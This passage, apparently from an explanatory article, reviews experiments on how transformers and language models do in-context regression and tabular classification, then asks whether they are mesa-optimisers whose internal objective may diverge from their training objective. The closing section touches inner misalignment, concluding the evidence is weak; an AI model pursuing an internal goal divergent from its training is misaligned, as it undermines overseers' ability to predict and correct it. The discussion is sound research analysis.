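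The model was also sensitive to changes that don't affect least squares. With ten examples and skewed inputs, renaming the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed its average error by 82%, and reversing the order of the examples changed it by 69%. Llama-3-8B attended most to the first and last examples. Least squares also weights examples unequally, but its weights depend on the inputs, not on position.

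With 500 examples and skewed inputs, TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict from tables, had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini. Reversing ten examples changed TabPFN's error by less than 1%. GPT-4o-mini's poor results therefore do not reflect a limit of transformers in general, and they fit Shen and colleagues' warning against grouping models trained for regression with models trained on text.

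In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify new rows without tools. It was the only one of the nine methods tested whose accuracy fell as the dimension, or number of columns, grew. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and the model could find and copy the right column among 60 others, so neither long numbers nor the table format explains the failure.

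In one of their experiments, they expanded two-dimensional data to as many as 64 columns, each a linear combination of the original two. The new columns contain no new information, so the least-squares fit makes the same predictions as before, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly.

In two dimensions, where Claude did well, its answers agreed with a Gaussian-process classifier on 91.6% of test points and with copying the nearest example's label on 91.0%. The first method combines many examples and the second uses only one, but the data barely distinguish them. On the real datasets, most of which have many more columns, the best of 252 standard models agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Asking the model did not help, because in 14 of 20 two-dimensional tasks the rule it described did not match the data.

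Such tests can rule out an algorithm, as the renaming and added-column experiments do for least squares on the raw numbers, but good accuracy alone doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. A model allowed to run code can also fit an exact regression by calling statistical software, in which case the software does the regression instead of attention.

### Are these models mesa-optimisers?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation. Hubinger and others introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, out of concern that such a model's internal objective might differ from its training objective. Von Oswald and co-authors applied the term to transformers in the 2023 paper that proposed the mesa-layer.

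The strongest support for the label comes from the single linear attention layer whose trained weights matched a step of gradient descent. This layer reduces the squared error on the examples in its prompt, which is a different error from the one that training reduced. Small networks trained on regression prompts therefore contain a learned procedure for fitting prompt data.

Whether that procedure counts as optimisation depends on the definition. One step from zero is the fixed formula x*'G(X'y/N), which neither compares candidate solutions nor checks whether the error has fallen. Hagiwara's most accurate network gave almost the same answers as least squares by dividing a covariance by a variance. If optimisation means searching internally for a solution, accurate predictions cannot show that a network did so.

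The internal objective can also differ from the training objective in these small models, though not dramatically. Training rewards accuracy on the new input rather than a close fit to the prompt's examples, which is why transformers trained on noisy prompts learned a ridge penalty. Hill and colleagues' transformer still applied the penalty on noiseless prompts, where it only made predictions worse.

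The objective in these networks is far from a lasting goal. It concerns only the pairs in the current prompt, and no coefficients carry over to the next one. The network outputs a number and has no actions to choose between, so the experiments could not reveal a preference about anything beyond the prompt even if one existed.

No one has proven that language models even run the fitting procedure. Deutch and colleagues' untrained models, which cannot have learned mesa-optimisation, matched the trained model on attention outputs. A language model could still run some other kind of optimisation, or pursue goals across many steps of a task, but evidence for either must come from experiments on that behaviour, not from the algebra of attention.
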